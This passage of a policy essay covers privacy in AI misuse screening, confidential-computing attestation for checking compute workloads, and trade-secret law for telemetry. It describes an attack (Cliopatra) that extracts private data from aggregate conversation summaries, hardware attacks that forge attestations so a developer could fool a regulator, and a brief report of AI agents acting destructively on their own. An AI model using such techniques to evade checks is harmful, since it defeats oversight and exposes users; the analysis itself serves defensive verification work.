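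Anthropic announced a version in September that is similar in most respects. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. The alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

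Screening is still compulsory for customers using the system, as The Stack noted, and only who holds the data changes. This helps a bank that doesn't want another company holding its records, but the benefit to the patient is less clear. If the chatbot company previously deleted her conversation at once and used a model with zero retention, nobody stored it. Now the chatbot company has to keep a copy for the checks, and its security may well be worse than Anthropic's.

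The customer also has to investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the queue as "now yours to staff". A large bank already employs people who do this work, but a chatbot company with twelve employees might have to ask a programmer to decide whether questions about lethal doses are a threat, a plea for help or part of a nurse's coursework.

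An alert to the customer works well if a thief is using the account, but a customer who is the attacker would learn from it which behaviour to change. OpenAI's category-and-severity signal partly solves this, but it gives OpenAI little information for checking whether the classifier was right. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the unresolved challenges.

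Outsiders have trouble checking these systems too. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard to verify. He also notes that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Customers therefore need to know what the system retains, even if it doesn't keep the text itself.

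### Scores and flagged cases

The simplest way to avoid storing text is to score each message as it passes and then discard it. This method misses the attacks that Houze and Anthropic describe, in which each request seems harmless on its own. It would still catch many careless users, and it exposes far less text than a 30-day log.

The scores can also reveal personal information. A record that someone using a hospital's chatbot triggered the self-harm category at 2.14 a.m. on Tuesday contains none of her words. But if the chatbot company attaches an identifier to each patient's requests, as companies often do to help trace abuse, anyone who can match the identifier to her name learns something about her health. Providers should set a deletion date for scores as well as text, and round the times if they only need weekly patterns.

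Keeping only flagged conversations is a compromise. Suppose the hospital's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, two of which involve serious misuse, and a classifier catches both but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations. The model company would keep 102 conversations for review instead of 100,000, but 100 of the 102 would belong to innocent people.

Those hundred patients are also unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier that looks for poisons, drugs and violence will tend to flag people who ask about overdoses, addiction or abuse at home, so a reviewer may see many of the most painful conversations even if they see few overall. Showing the reviewer only the passage that caused the flag would expose less personal data, but the reviewer often needs the surrounding text to tell that the person is a nurse. The company could have an automated system check the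 context first and pass on only the cases that remain doubtful.

### Aggregate analysis

A model company can also study large numbers of conversations without its staff reading any of them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still seem to contain private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many people wanted help with job applications, but not who they were.

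Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the topics with 94 per cent accuracy. In real traffic, Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its ordinary classifiers, which sometimes missed harmful text when users asked for translations and wrongly flagged some job applications and role-playing games.

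These are good results for finding common behaviour, but Clio's privacy depends partly on discarding small groups, and a serious attack may involve only a few people. With a minimum of 100 accounts, five people planning an attack on a hospital would not appear in the results unless their conversations resembled a larger group's. Lowering the minimum would make them easier to find, but it would also make other users easier to identify. Anthropic also had to trace the spam network back to particular accounts to shut it down, so this use was less private than publishing a table of topics.

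The summaries can leak personal data. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a reconstruction of the system by adding conversations written so that the software would group them with a target's conversation and the group's summary would repeat what the target had said. Knowing only a synthetic patient's basic demographics and one symptom, they extracted the patient's medical history in about 39 per cent of cases. An attacker would need to see the summaries, which normally stay within the company unless it publishes them. Still, the result shows that removing names and setting a minimum group size don't guarantee privacy.

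Differential privacy could mathematically limit how much any one conversation affects the output. The noise it adds would also hide small groups, so it is better suited to studying how people use AI than to finding attackers. It also doesn't necessarily protect companies. If 200 engineers at one firm ask about the same unreleased chip, they pass a 100-account minimum, and the group's description may reveal the firm's project without naming any engineer.

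### Whether misuse justifies reading private text

The patient never agreed to let a model company read her message, but reading content can help protect people outside the conversation, such as victims of cyberattacks, who didn't agree to be harmed either. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated attacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Power readings and bills can't reveal most of this. A model company's product also writes answers rather than just carrying messages, so the company has supplied any working attack code they contain. It seems reasonable to expect the company to check its answers for such code.

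Critics worry that a monitoring system built for one purpose will be used for others. A classifier that searches for bioweapons can be made to search for other topics with a small change, and governments may ask for such a change. OpenAI already refers some cases to law enforcement. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a small number for a service of ChatGPT's size, but OpenAI gave no baseline to compare it with. To judge the practice, the public would need to know how many conversations staff read, how many referrals concerned a real danger, and how many led police to visit someone harmless, such as a person writing a crime novel.

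People may also withhold information if they suspect that a stranger might read their messages. A patient may leave out an overdose or a violent husband, and the chatbot will then give her worse advice. Nobody would count this harm, because it comes from details and questions that people left out.

The argument for content screening is strongest when a model company checks its own model's use for a short, published list of serious harms, because the company already handles the text and automated systems can do most of the reading. The argument is much weaker for an infrastructure provider. A duty to read all inference traffic would require AWS or Azure to read the memory of tenants who have given no cause for suspicion, and a few companies would be inspecting the data of hospitals, law firms and newspapers. In the United States, such a duty could also raise constitutional problems, because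 courts may treat a search that the government directs as the government's own.

If infrastructure providers don't check inference for misuse, an attacker can avoid the model companies' classifiers by running an open-weight model on rented GPUs. The provider has other evidence of cyberattacks, because an attack has to leave its network and the victim can often report where it came from. The provider can then investigate that one tenant. Help with a biological weapon may leave no such evidence, and neither telemetry nor a victim's complaint would reveal it in time. A government that considers this risk too great could restrict who may rent large clusters or which models developers release, though both measures would burden many legitimate users. Reading every tenant's conversations would also burden them, and a determined attacker could avoid it by buying a few GPUs.

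The patient has very little influence over this, so the hospital has to negotiate for her. It can require the chatbot company to name the model and every company that handles the text in readable form, to use only features that zero retention covers, and to report any change in the terms. It can also require that clinically trained staff review flags about self-harm. Two sentences above the chat window can tell patients who may read their messages and for how long, so that someone with a particularly private question could call instead.

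## Proving facts about a workload with confidential computing

A hospital can negotiate over who may read its patients' messages, but it can't easily check that the companies keep to the agreement. Confidential computing uses hardware to enforce part of that agreement. The workload runs inside a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't read. The chips sign evidence of this, which the customer can check before sending any data.

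The same hardware makes workloads harder to check, because it hides a training run just as effectively as a patient's message. But it can also sign a single fact about a workload for a regulator without revealing the files.

### How a confidential job runs

The protection needs two kinds of chip. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The GPU has a confidential mode, which Nvidia introduced with the Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the sequence from start-up to shutdown. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it on an H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its driver. In outline:

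1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator never holds.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect their traffic.
4. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine's software, and the GPU signs one on its own firmware and settings. This is attestation. The reports contain hashes, which change if anyone alters the software.
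5. The customer, or a service it trusts, checks the signatures and compares the hashes with known good values. If they match, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. Users' prompts come in encrypted, and the answers go out encrypted.
7. When the job ends, the chips destroy the keys and wipe the GPU's memory.

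If an operator started the machine with altered software, the customer's check would fail and the operator couldn't open the encrypted file. The GPU also does not accept work until someone marks it as ready after attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025).

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential mode controls who may read the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt it, so the weights are in readable form there. One exception is the RTX PRO 6000, which has its memory on separate chips and encrypts the traffic to them. Data passing between the GPUs in eight-GPU Hopper servers is also unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it.

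### What stays visible to the operator

The operator still knows how many GPUs the customer is using and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much data enters and leaves. Encryption barely changes the length of a file, so the operator can estimate a model's size from the amount of data sent to the GPUs at start-up.

Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the H100. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but most of the accompanying metadata is unencrypted, so the operator can see when commands start and finish. Larger transfers on that route also take measurably longer, which gives the operator some indication of their size.

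### Which readings remain in confidential mode

Confidential mode blocks inspection of content even when the contract permits it. If Google used its right to review the data of a customer it suspected of abuse, it would find only ciphertext.

The mode also removes some telemetry. Nvidia's white paper and operations guide identify several of the readings it removes but don't list those that remain. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what it is doing. The GPU also limits the server's management controller to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail", which presumably includes temperature and might include power.

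Nvidia (2025) tells operators in its operations guide not to install the GPU driver on the host. The driver goes in the customer's virtual machine, and the nine NVML readings used by the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* are also there.

At least some of those nine still work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a B200 drew 545 watts at 68 per cent utilisation in confidential mode, compared with 577 watts at 70 per cent in normal mode on the same work. It also reports the memory in use. The utilisation and memory readings were most likely taken inside the virtual machine, because the driver was there.

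| Reading | Inside the customer's virtual machine | Available to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes, in tests on a B200 | Yes, from the server's supply; the GPU's own figure is uncertain |
| GPU utilisation | Yes, in tests on a B200 | No documented route |
| Memory in use | Yes, in tests on a B200 | Only a rough estimate from encrypted transfers |
| Temperature | Probably | Probably, as card health |
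| Clock speeds, memory utilisation | Probably, but Nvidia doesn't confirm it | No documented route |
| Data to and from the host | Probably | Yes, by counting ciphertext |
| Performance counters and profiling tools | No | No |

The operator loses less than the table suggests, because the tenant often runs the driver even in an ordinary virtual machine. The bigger loss is that an operator who suspects misuse can no longer look into the virtual machine or query the management controller, as it could without confidential mode. An operator that followed Nvidia's advice to disable telemetry for sensitive work would lose still more.

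Nvidia also offers a developer mode that turns the performance counters back on. A provider couldn't secretly use it on a customer who checks attestation, because a GPU in that mode fails the check.

The readings still available in confidential mode can differ from those in ordinary mode. When Asad and Grunseid served a small model with unmodified software and 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode lowered utilisation from 74 to 57 per cent and power from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU kept waiting for transfers. With better-tuned software, the readings showed almost no change. In some cases, a GPU left in a bad state by an earlier job reported 100 per cent utilisation until someone rebooted the machine. A classifier trained on ordinary jobs would need retesting before anyone relied on it in confidential mode.

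A meter on the server or the building still works under confidential computing, so a provider can look for the repeating pattern of a large training run from outside. It needs the customer's cooperation to get anything the chip itself measures.

### One signed fact, worked through

Suppose a company rents eight servers with eight B200s each for April and tells a regulator that it uses them only to serve its model, which has 100 billion weights. The regulator, acting as the checker, wants to confirm this and to know roughly how much computing the model did. The company doesn't want anyone to see its weights or its users' prompts.

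The two sides first agree on a small measuring program. Each side reads the source code and builds the program to confirm that they get the same hash. The company adds the program to the virtual machine's image, next to the serving software, and locks the image so that nobody, including its own administrators, can log in or change anything after start-up. The lock is essential because the attestation covers the software only as it was at start-up, so the hash would stay the same if an administrator edited the measuring program later.

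At start-up, the measuring program creates a signing key that never leaves the virtual machine and puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the processor's attestation report. The checker can then tell that anything signed with that key came from the agreed program. The program hashes the weights as they load and compares the result with a hash the company registered earlier.

It then counts tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so each token takes about 2×10^11 operations. If the service processes 200 billion tokens in April, the total is about 4×10^22 operations.

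On 30 April the program releases one statement that the registered model ran on these 64 GPUs for 720 hours, that no other model was loaded, and that the total was between 10^22 and 10^23 operations. The statement includes a fresh random number from the checker to prevent reuse.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Everything about its own workload, plus the exact contents of the statement | Nothing is hidden from it except the signing key |
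| Provider | GPUs and hours rented, power, traffic volume, the model's approximate size | Weights, prompts, answers, the exact number of tokens |
| Checker | That the registered model ran, on which GPUs, for how long, and the band for operations | Weights, prompts, answers, the exact number of tokens |

The program reports a match instead of printing the hash, because anyone with a copy of a public model could recognise its hash, and a new hash every few weeks would reveal a company's release schedule. The company could also mix a secret random number into the hash it registers, so that the regulator couldn't recognise a public model either.

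The statement covers only the machines that produced it. The company could run an honest service on these 64 GPUs and train a model on others, so the checker also needs the provider's billing records. Each GPU has its own certificate, which the checker can match against the provider's list of GPUs the company rented. If the provider billed for 720 hours on each GPU and the statement covered only 500, the company would have to account for the remaining 14,080 GPU-hours.

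A match shows only that the weights are identical to the registered ones. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a company that updates its model every week has to register each new version. The hash gives no information about safety unless somebody has tested the model it belongs to.

### Demonstrated proofs and proposed ones

Companies already sell services that prove which chip and which software image a customer is using. Proving which weights were loaded requires little extra work, since the software that loads them can also compute their hash.

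Researchers have built prototypes that prove other facts about a workload. In 2025 a team at the University of Cambridge demonstrated Attestable Audits, which runs a safety benchmark on a model inside a trusted execution environment and signs the result, without showing the auditor the weights or the developer the test questions. Laminator, an earlier prototype from the University of Waterloo and Aalto University, used Intel hardware to sign statements about a model's accuracy and which dataset it was trained on. Both projects used models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most.

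The operations count in the example is still a proposal. Monfared and colleagues warn that confidential mode protects the workload but doesn't guarantee an account of the resources it used. The count therefore depends on software in the customer's virtual machine. Nobody appears to have published a working version of the count for a large GPU cluster, or a signed proof that a whole cluster did no training.

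### Services on sale in 2026

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated copy of a model, either Cohere's own or an open model such as Gemma or Qwen. In the encrypted version, neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompts or answers, according to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*. If the chatbot company used this version, it would help the patient whose message passed through five companies. Because Cohere's staff can't read suspicious conversations either, any screening for misuse has to run inside the protected environment or on the customer's side.

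Cohere's director of serving inference, Manoj Govindassamy, told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Intel's Trust Authority service holds the expected hashes and compares them with the virtual machine's hashes when the machine starts. Kerner found it unclear whether the system repeats this check for every request or runs it only once at start-up, which matters to a customer whose service runs for months. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

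Govindassamy said the encrypted version costs no more than the standard one. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* still describes a beta with separate pricing, so a buyer should ask Cohere which pricing applies.

Vast Data, a data infrastructure company, launched DataEnclave the same month, and it comes closer to a workload check. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, reports that DataEnclave logs each attestation and key release. By the company's account, these logs show which workloads ran and under what policies, without revealing data or weights. A regulator could use such a log to confirm that only approved software received the key to a model, but would still have to know what that software does.

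### The cost in speed

Three sets of measurements from 2026 differ widely on how much confidential computing slows AI workloads, and all three come from companies with a stake in the technology. Verma and Drean, who wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Nvidia published the third set in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

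| Source | Hardware | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% less throughput when well configured; 30–40% less with stock software | 10–13% slower |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Wait between tokens about 1% to more than 100% longer | 18–32% less throughput |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | Not measured |

Nvidia advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but in its own table only two of the 14 settings lost 2 per cent or less. The average loss was still small, at nearly 4 per cent.

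The large differences come mainly from software. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, but each command from the CPU took about 12 microseconds longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests. vLLM, a popular serving program, sends about 185 commands to produce each round of tokens, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a round that otherwise takes 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141 to 4 per cent.

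Training loses more throughput because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of about 30 per cent when fine-tuning with a LoRA add-on and about 20 per cent for full fine-tuning. If a frontier run had similar losses, 90 days of training would become 100 days at a 10 per cent loss and 132 days at 32 per cent.

But nobody in these studies trained on more than one server. Nvidia's operations guide from late 2025 lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, as unsupported in confidential mode. Large training runs depend on it, so for now confidential computing is far more practical for proving what a company serves than for proving what it trained.

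### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. They could then forge attestations for a machine with no protection. The forgeries also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode, because it relies on the processor. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had broken similar protections on systems with older memory, and the Battering RAM device cost about $50.

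Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the technology to stop physical attacks like these. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk. Its white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, was published two months before TEE.fail and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Yet its listed goals include preventing devices inserted on the memory connection, like the one TEE.fail used, from leaking data.

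The vendors' reply is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its cloud company's guards and mainly fears remote intruders. It is much weaker when a regulator is checking a developer that owns its data centre. The developer has a reason to cheat, and it has the machine, the tools and plenty of time to extract a key, which might let it sign any statement it liked. The regulator would need seals on the servers and surprise inspections, or a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the key. A building's power meter would be enough to expose large discrepancies, such as a cluster drawing full power for a month while the developer signs statements that it is nearly idle.

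The GPU's own memory is harder to attack. Gu and colleagues consider probing it with hardware difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues warn that someone with hardware probes could read the unencrypted weights there, and propose scattering them around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

Gu and colleagues also found that a hostile host might be able to use software to repeat, reorder or drop some commands without reading them, because the H100's command bookkeeping is unencrypted. A measuring program that counted commands could then get the wrong total. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia.

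### Trusting Nvidia and the measuring code

Every GPU attestation depends on Nvidia. Its root certificate is used to authenticate each chip. Under Nvidia's published product terms, its services also supply the list of known good firmware and confirm that certificates are still valid. A customer can compare the firmware hashes on its own machines, but it still compares them against Nvidia's list. If Nvidia signed firmware with a flaw or a back door, whether by mistake or under government pressure, the GPU would still pass attestation.

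Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 and found 1,042 that still returned values to the host in confidential mode. The share returning values fell from about 8 per cent to 0.02 per cent, but Nvidia hasn't documented what the remaining addresses do, although the researchers asked it to.

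The measuring program in the example is short enough for both sides to read, and the fixed format of its one monthly statement leaves almost no room to leak secrets. But the program gets its token count from the serving software, which is far larger. If the company modified that software to train a model in the background or to report false counts, the measuring program would sign a false statement without detecting the change. The checker therefore has to inspect or trust everything in the image that can send work to the GPU.

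For inference this is often acceptable, because many companies serve secret weights with open-source software. For training, the code is also secret. An independent laboratory could read it under a confidentiality agreement and give the regulator only the hash of the version it approved. But developers often change their training code, sometimes in the middle of a run, and the laboratory would have to approve a new hash after each change. The laboratory might instead review only a thin layer of software that all work must pass through to reach the GPU. That would keep the training code private, but the layer would have to recognise training on its own, even when the code above it was disguised as something else.

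## Protecting trade secrets in the records that checks create

Checks create records about a customer even when they never open the customer's files. The provider stores readings and the scores it calculates from them. The customer declares what its chips are for, and when a classifier flags a job, an investigator writes down the customer's explanation. Copies of these records may go to an auditor or a regulator. The records contain no weights or code, but someone could steal or publish the records, or use them to compete with the customer. The investigator's notes may be the most damaging, because they explain in plain English what the readings mean.

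Providers may also share these records more widely than the customer expects. Heim and colleagues found that providers already share customer and usage records with other companies to prevent fraud, and with outside vendors for marketing.

### One log of a training run

Suppose a provider rents 24,000 H100s to a developer and keeps an hourly log of power draw and network traffic. On 12 January all the chips go from nearly idle to full load. They run steadily for 35 days, stop for four, and then run for another 100, until the end of May. In July the load on some of them starts to rise and fall daily.

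| What the log shows | What a competitor might conclude | How safe the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|
| Full load from 12 January | A large training run has started, and a new model may follow in the summer | Fairly safe |
| 24,000 chips for 100 days | The main run took about 8×10^25 operations, assuming 40 per cent utilisation | Within a factor of about two; the model's size is much less certain |
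| A stop after 35 days, then a new start | The first attempt failed | Doubtful, because the developer may have finished a smaller model |
| A third more traffic between servers after the restart | The developer changed the architecture, or how it spreads the model over the chips | Weak without other evidence |
| A daily rise and fall from July | The product is on sale, and demand is growing or shrinking | Safe, if the log covers several weeks |

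The first attempt used about 20 million chip-hours, which would cost $40 million at $2 per chip-hour. A competitor considering a similar design would want to know that the attempt had failed, although the log doesn't show why the developer stopped.

### Whether the log contains trade secrets under US law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (in Title 18 of the U.S. Code) is the federal law on stolen business secrets. It protects almost any kind of business or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

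The start date and the failed attempt probably meet the second condition, at least until the developer announces the model. The first is harder to meet, because a developer that rents machines can't hide their power draw from the provider that supplies the electricity. But the developer can make the provider promise to keep the readings confidential. Sharing a secret normally ends its protection unless the recipient owes a duty of confidence.

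Standard cloud contracts include little about readings that a provider takes from its own equipment. If the developer accepted those terms without asking for more, the provider could argue that the developer took no reasonable measures to protect what the readings reveal. The provider could add that it learned this information from its own meters, and that the Act doesn't treat independent derivation or other lawful acquisition as improper. The developer would reply that the Act also covers people who learn a secret in circumstances that oblige them to limit its use, and that a company renting out a data centre is in that position. It is hard to predict which side would win, so the developer should add one sentence to the contract requiring the provider to keep the readings confidential and use them only for maintenance, billing and the check.

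The Act deals more clearly with leaks. A competitor that bribes an engineer for the log has used improper means. Suppose instead that a competitor renting from the same cloud finds the developer's readings on its own dashboard by mistake. It may not use them if, before materially changing its position, it has reason to know that they are secret and that it got them by accident.

A court can order the competitor to stop the misuse and pay for the developer's losses, and can add up to twice that amount if the conduct was wilful and malicious. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the misuse or should have discovered it. But a competitor that brings a launch forward by two weeks can give many other reasons for doing so, and the developer may never learn that anyone saw the log.

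### Secrets in a regulator's hands

Once a federal agency has the log, the Trade Secrets Act, an older criminal law, also applies. An official who reveals a company's confidential information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. The Act covers "operations" and "style of work" as well as trade secrets, so it would probably cover the whole log.

The Trade Secrets Act does not mention a cloud company's own staff, or the private auditors who would receive the reports in some proposals. A developer cannot sue under the Act either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that it gives private parties no right to sue. Congress has used broader wording for banks. The next section of the Code punishes any examiner, "public or private", who discloses a bank's borrowers without permission. A law on workload checks could copy that wording.

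Criminal penalties don't stop every leak. In 2024 a court sentenced a contractor for the US tax authority to five years in prison for giving journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

#### Monsanto's pesticide data

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading case on secrets that a company submits to a regulator. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. Congress then allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to use such data when judging other companies' products, and to publish some of it.

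The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken anything from Monsanto depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972 the law was silent. Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy, and the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee it.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 Monsanto could mark data as a trade secret, and the law promised to protect it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
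- After September 1978 the law said in advance how the agency would use and disclose the data. Monsanto could accept those terms in return for the right to sell its product, or keep the data to itself.

Even for the middle period, the Court left Monsanto to seek compensation and overturned the order that had stopped the agency from using the new provisions.

A developer should therefore look for an explicit promise of confidentiality in any rule that sends its log to the government. If the rule reserves a right to publish, *Monsanto* gives the developer little protection. The developer should also ask for a limit on internal use, because an agency could harm it without publishing anything, for example by using its log as a benchmark when questioning another developer.

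The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto chose to apply for a registration, while a provider might have to hand over the log of a developer that had applied for nothing. In 2015 the Court distinguished *Monsanto* in a case about raisin growers and refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. A developer could argue that training a model isn't such a benefit either. It would still have to estimate the value in money of losing a lead of a few months, and by then its competitors would have the information.

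#### A request under the Freedom of Information Act

A journalist or a competitor can also request the log from the agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The Act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice publishes a guide to the case law, and applying the exemption to the log gives a different result at each step of the analysis.

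The log probably isn't a trade secret for this purpose. The leading courts define trade secrets more narrowly than the 2016 Act does, as things like formulas and processes directly connected with making a product. The agency would have to show that the log is commercial information, that it came from a "person" (which includes a company), and that it is confidential.

The developer's bill is plainly commercial because it records the purchase of a service. It is less clear that the power readings are commercial, particularly in California and the other western states covered by the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). The Labor Department had withheld 16,755 reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces. A security company argued that the number of guards it employed revealed how many hours of guarding it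 could sell. The court found the link too indirect, since sales also depend on schedules, wages and other factors, and upheld an order to release the reports. A judge could similarly reason that the number of busy chips is only one factor in what a developer will eventually sell. The developer's best answer is that the power readings also describe computing it has bought.

Whether readings can be kept secret also depends on where they came from. A log that the provider submits comes from a company, but it is less clear whether readings from a regulator's own meter on the building do. Courts have protected government inspectors' observations of a company's raisins, but not the results of tests that government staff ran on hearing aids with their own equipment. A regulator that installs its own meter to get readings it can trust might therefore find it harder to keep them secret.

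The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that information is confidential only if its owner actually keeps it private. It left open whether the government must also have promised to keep it secret. Several judges have ruled that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information.

The developer may not hear about the request. In the Labor Department case, the agency notified the contractors that had filed the reports, and released the reports of those that didn't object. The provider filed the training log, so it would get the notice, but it has less to lose than the developer if the log is released. The contract should require the provider to pass on any such notice at once and to object if the developer asks.

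Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by explicitly exempting these records from disclosure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already exempts information that the Commerce Department obtains through licence applications, required reports and enforcement, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Logs that an operator files under November's export rule should therefore be safer than logs sent to an agency that can rely only on Exemption 4.

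### The European rules

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret in much the same way as US law, but it specifies that "the person lawfully in control of the information" must take the reasonable steps to keep it secret. For the log, that person could be the provider, which owns the meters, or the developer, whose plans the readings reveal. The directive also forbids unauthorised copying of files from which someone could deduce a secret, a description that fits telemetry well. But this protection applies only to files that the secret's holder lawfully controls, so it also depends on who controls the log. The directive leaves in place other laws that require companies to give secrets to public authorities, or allow the authorities to disclose them.

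Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. If the European Commission wanted to know whether a run had passed 10^25 operations, it could ask for the total, but it would need a further reason to ask for hourly readings.

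The duty of confidentiality also covers any person or company involved in applying the Act, including outside experts whom the American Trade Secrets Act might not cover. The duty doesn't clearly cover a provider that keeps readings for its own purposes. The article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a developer can't assume that its log will stay in Europe.

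*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. For a general-purpose model, the authorities can see technical documentation, companies that build on the model get the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that Article 78 favours companies, because claiming confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access, while regulators must meet an undefined test of strict necessity. Article 78 does not give a company a right to refuse a justified request, but a developer can dispute what is necessary, and a two-month dispute could last through much of a training run. The Commission could shorten such disputes by publishing a standard list of readings for each question it expects to ask.

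### Providers that compete with their customers

The law on disclosure does little to stop a provider from learning from its own records. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft ran workload checks, it could hold the training log of a rival, or of a company that competes with one it partly owns.

In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, this information included development methods, confidential chip designs, and customer and revenue figures, which the cloud companies could use to build competing products. Commissioner Holyoak supported publishing the report but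 dissented from the section that contains this finding.

The report shows that several likely checkers already have close commercial ties to the companies they would check. It is not evidence that a provider studied an ordinary tenant's telemetry, because the developers had agreed to these partnerships.

The usual safeguard is internal separation. The staff who run the check would report to the head of security or legal affairs, not to cloud sales or model development. They would use their own accounts and databases, and would have to wait some months before moving to a team that builds models or manages investments. The separation has to cover database administrators as well, since they can read the records without belonging to the team.

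Experience in other industries is not very reassuring. When an American telephone customer moves to a rival, the rival notifies the old carrier so that it can transfer the number. Verizon used these notices, which contained little more than a name, a number and a date, to identify departing customers and offer them discounts and gift cards to stay. In 2008 the communications regulator ruled that this broke a law allowing carriers to use a competitor's information only for the purpose for which they received it, and an appeals court agreed the next year.

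Amazon had an internal rule against using data on individual sellers to develop its own products. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done so anyway. The European Commission closed a related case in 2022 after Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. The Commission did not find that Amazon had broken the law.

These are all failures that became public, so we can't tell from them how often separation works, and none involved GPU readings. They do suggest that a policy needs outside enforcement when the information is commercially useful. The telephone law is a good model because it limits what the company may do with the information, and a regulator can enforce that limit without proving the information was a trade secret.

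### Security tests of 25 AI clouds

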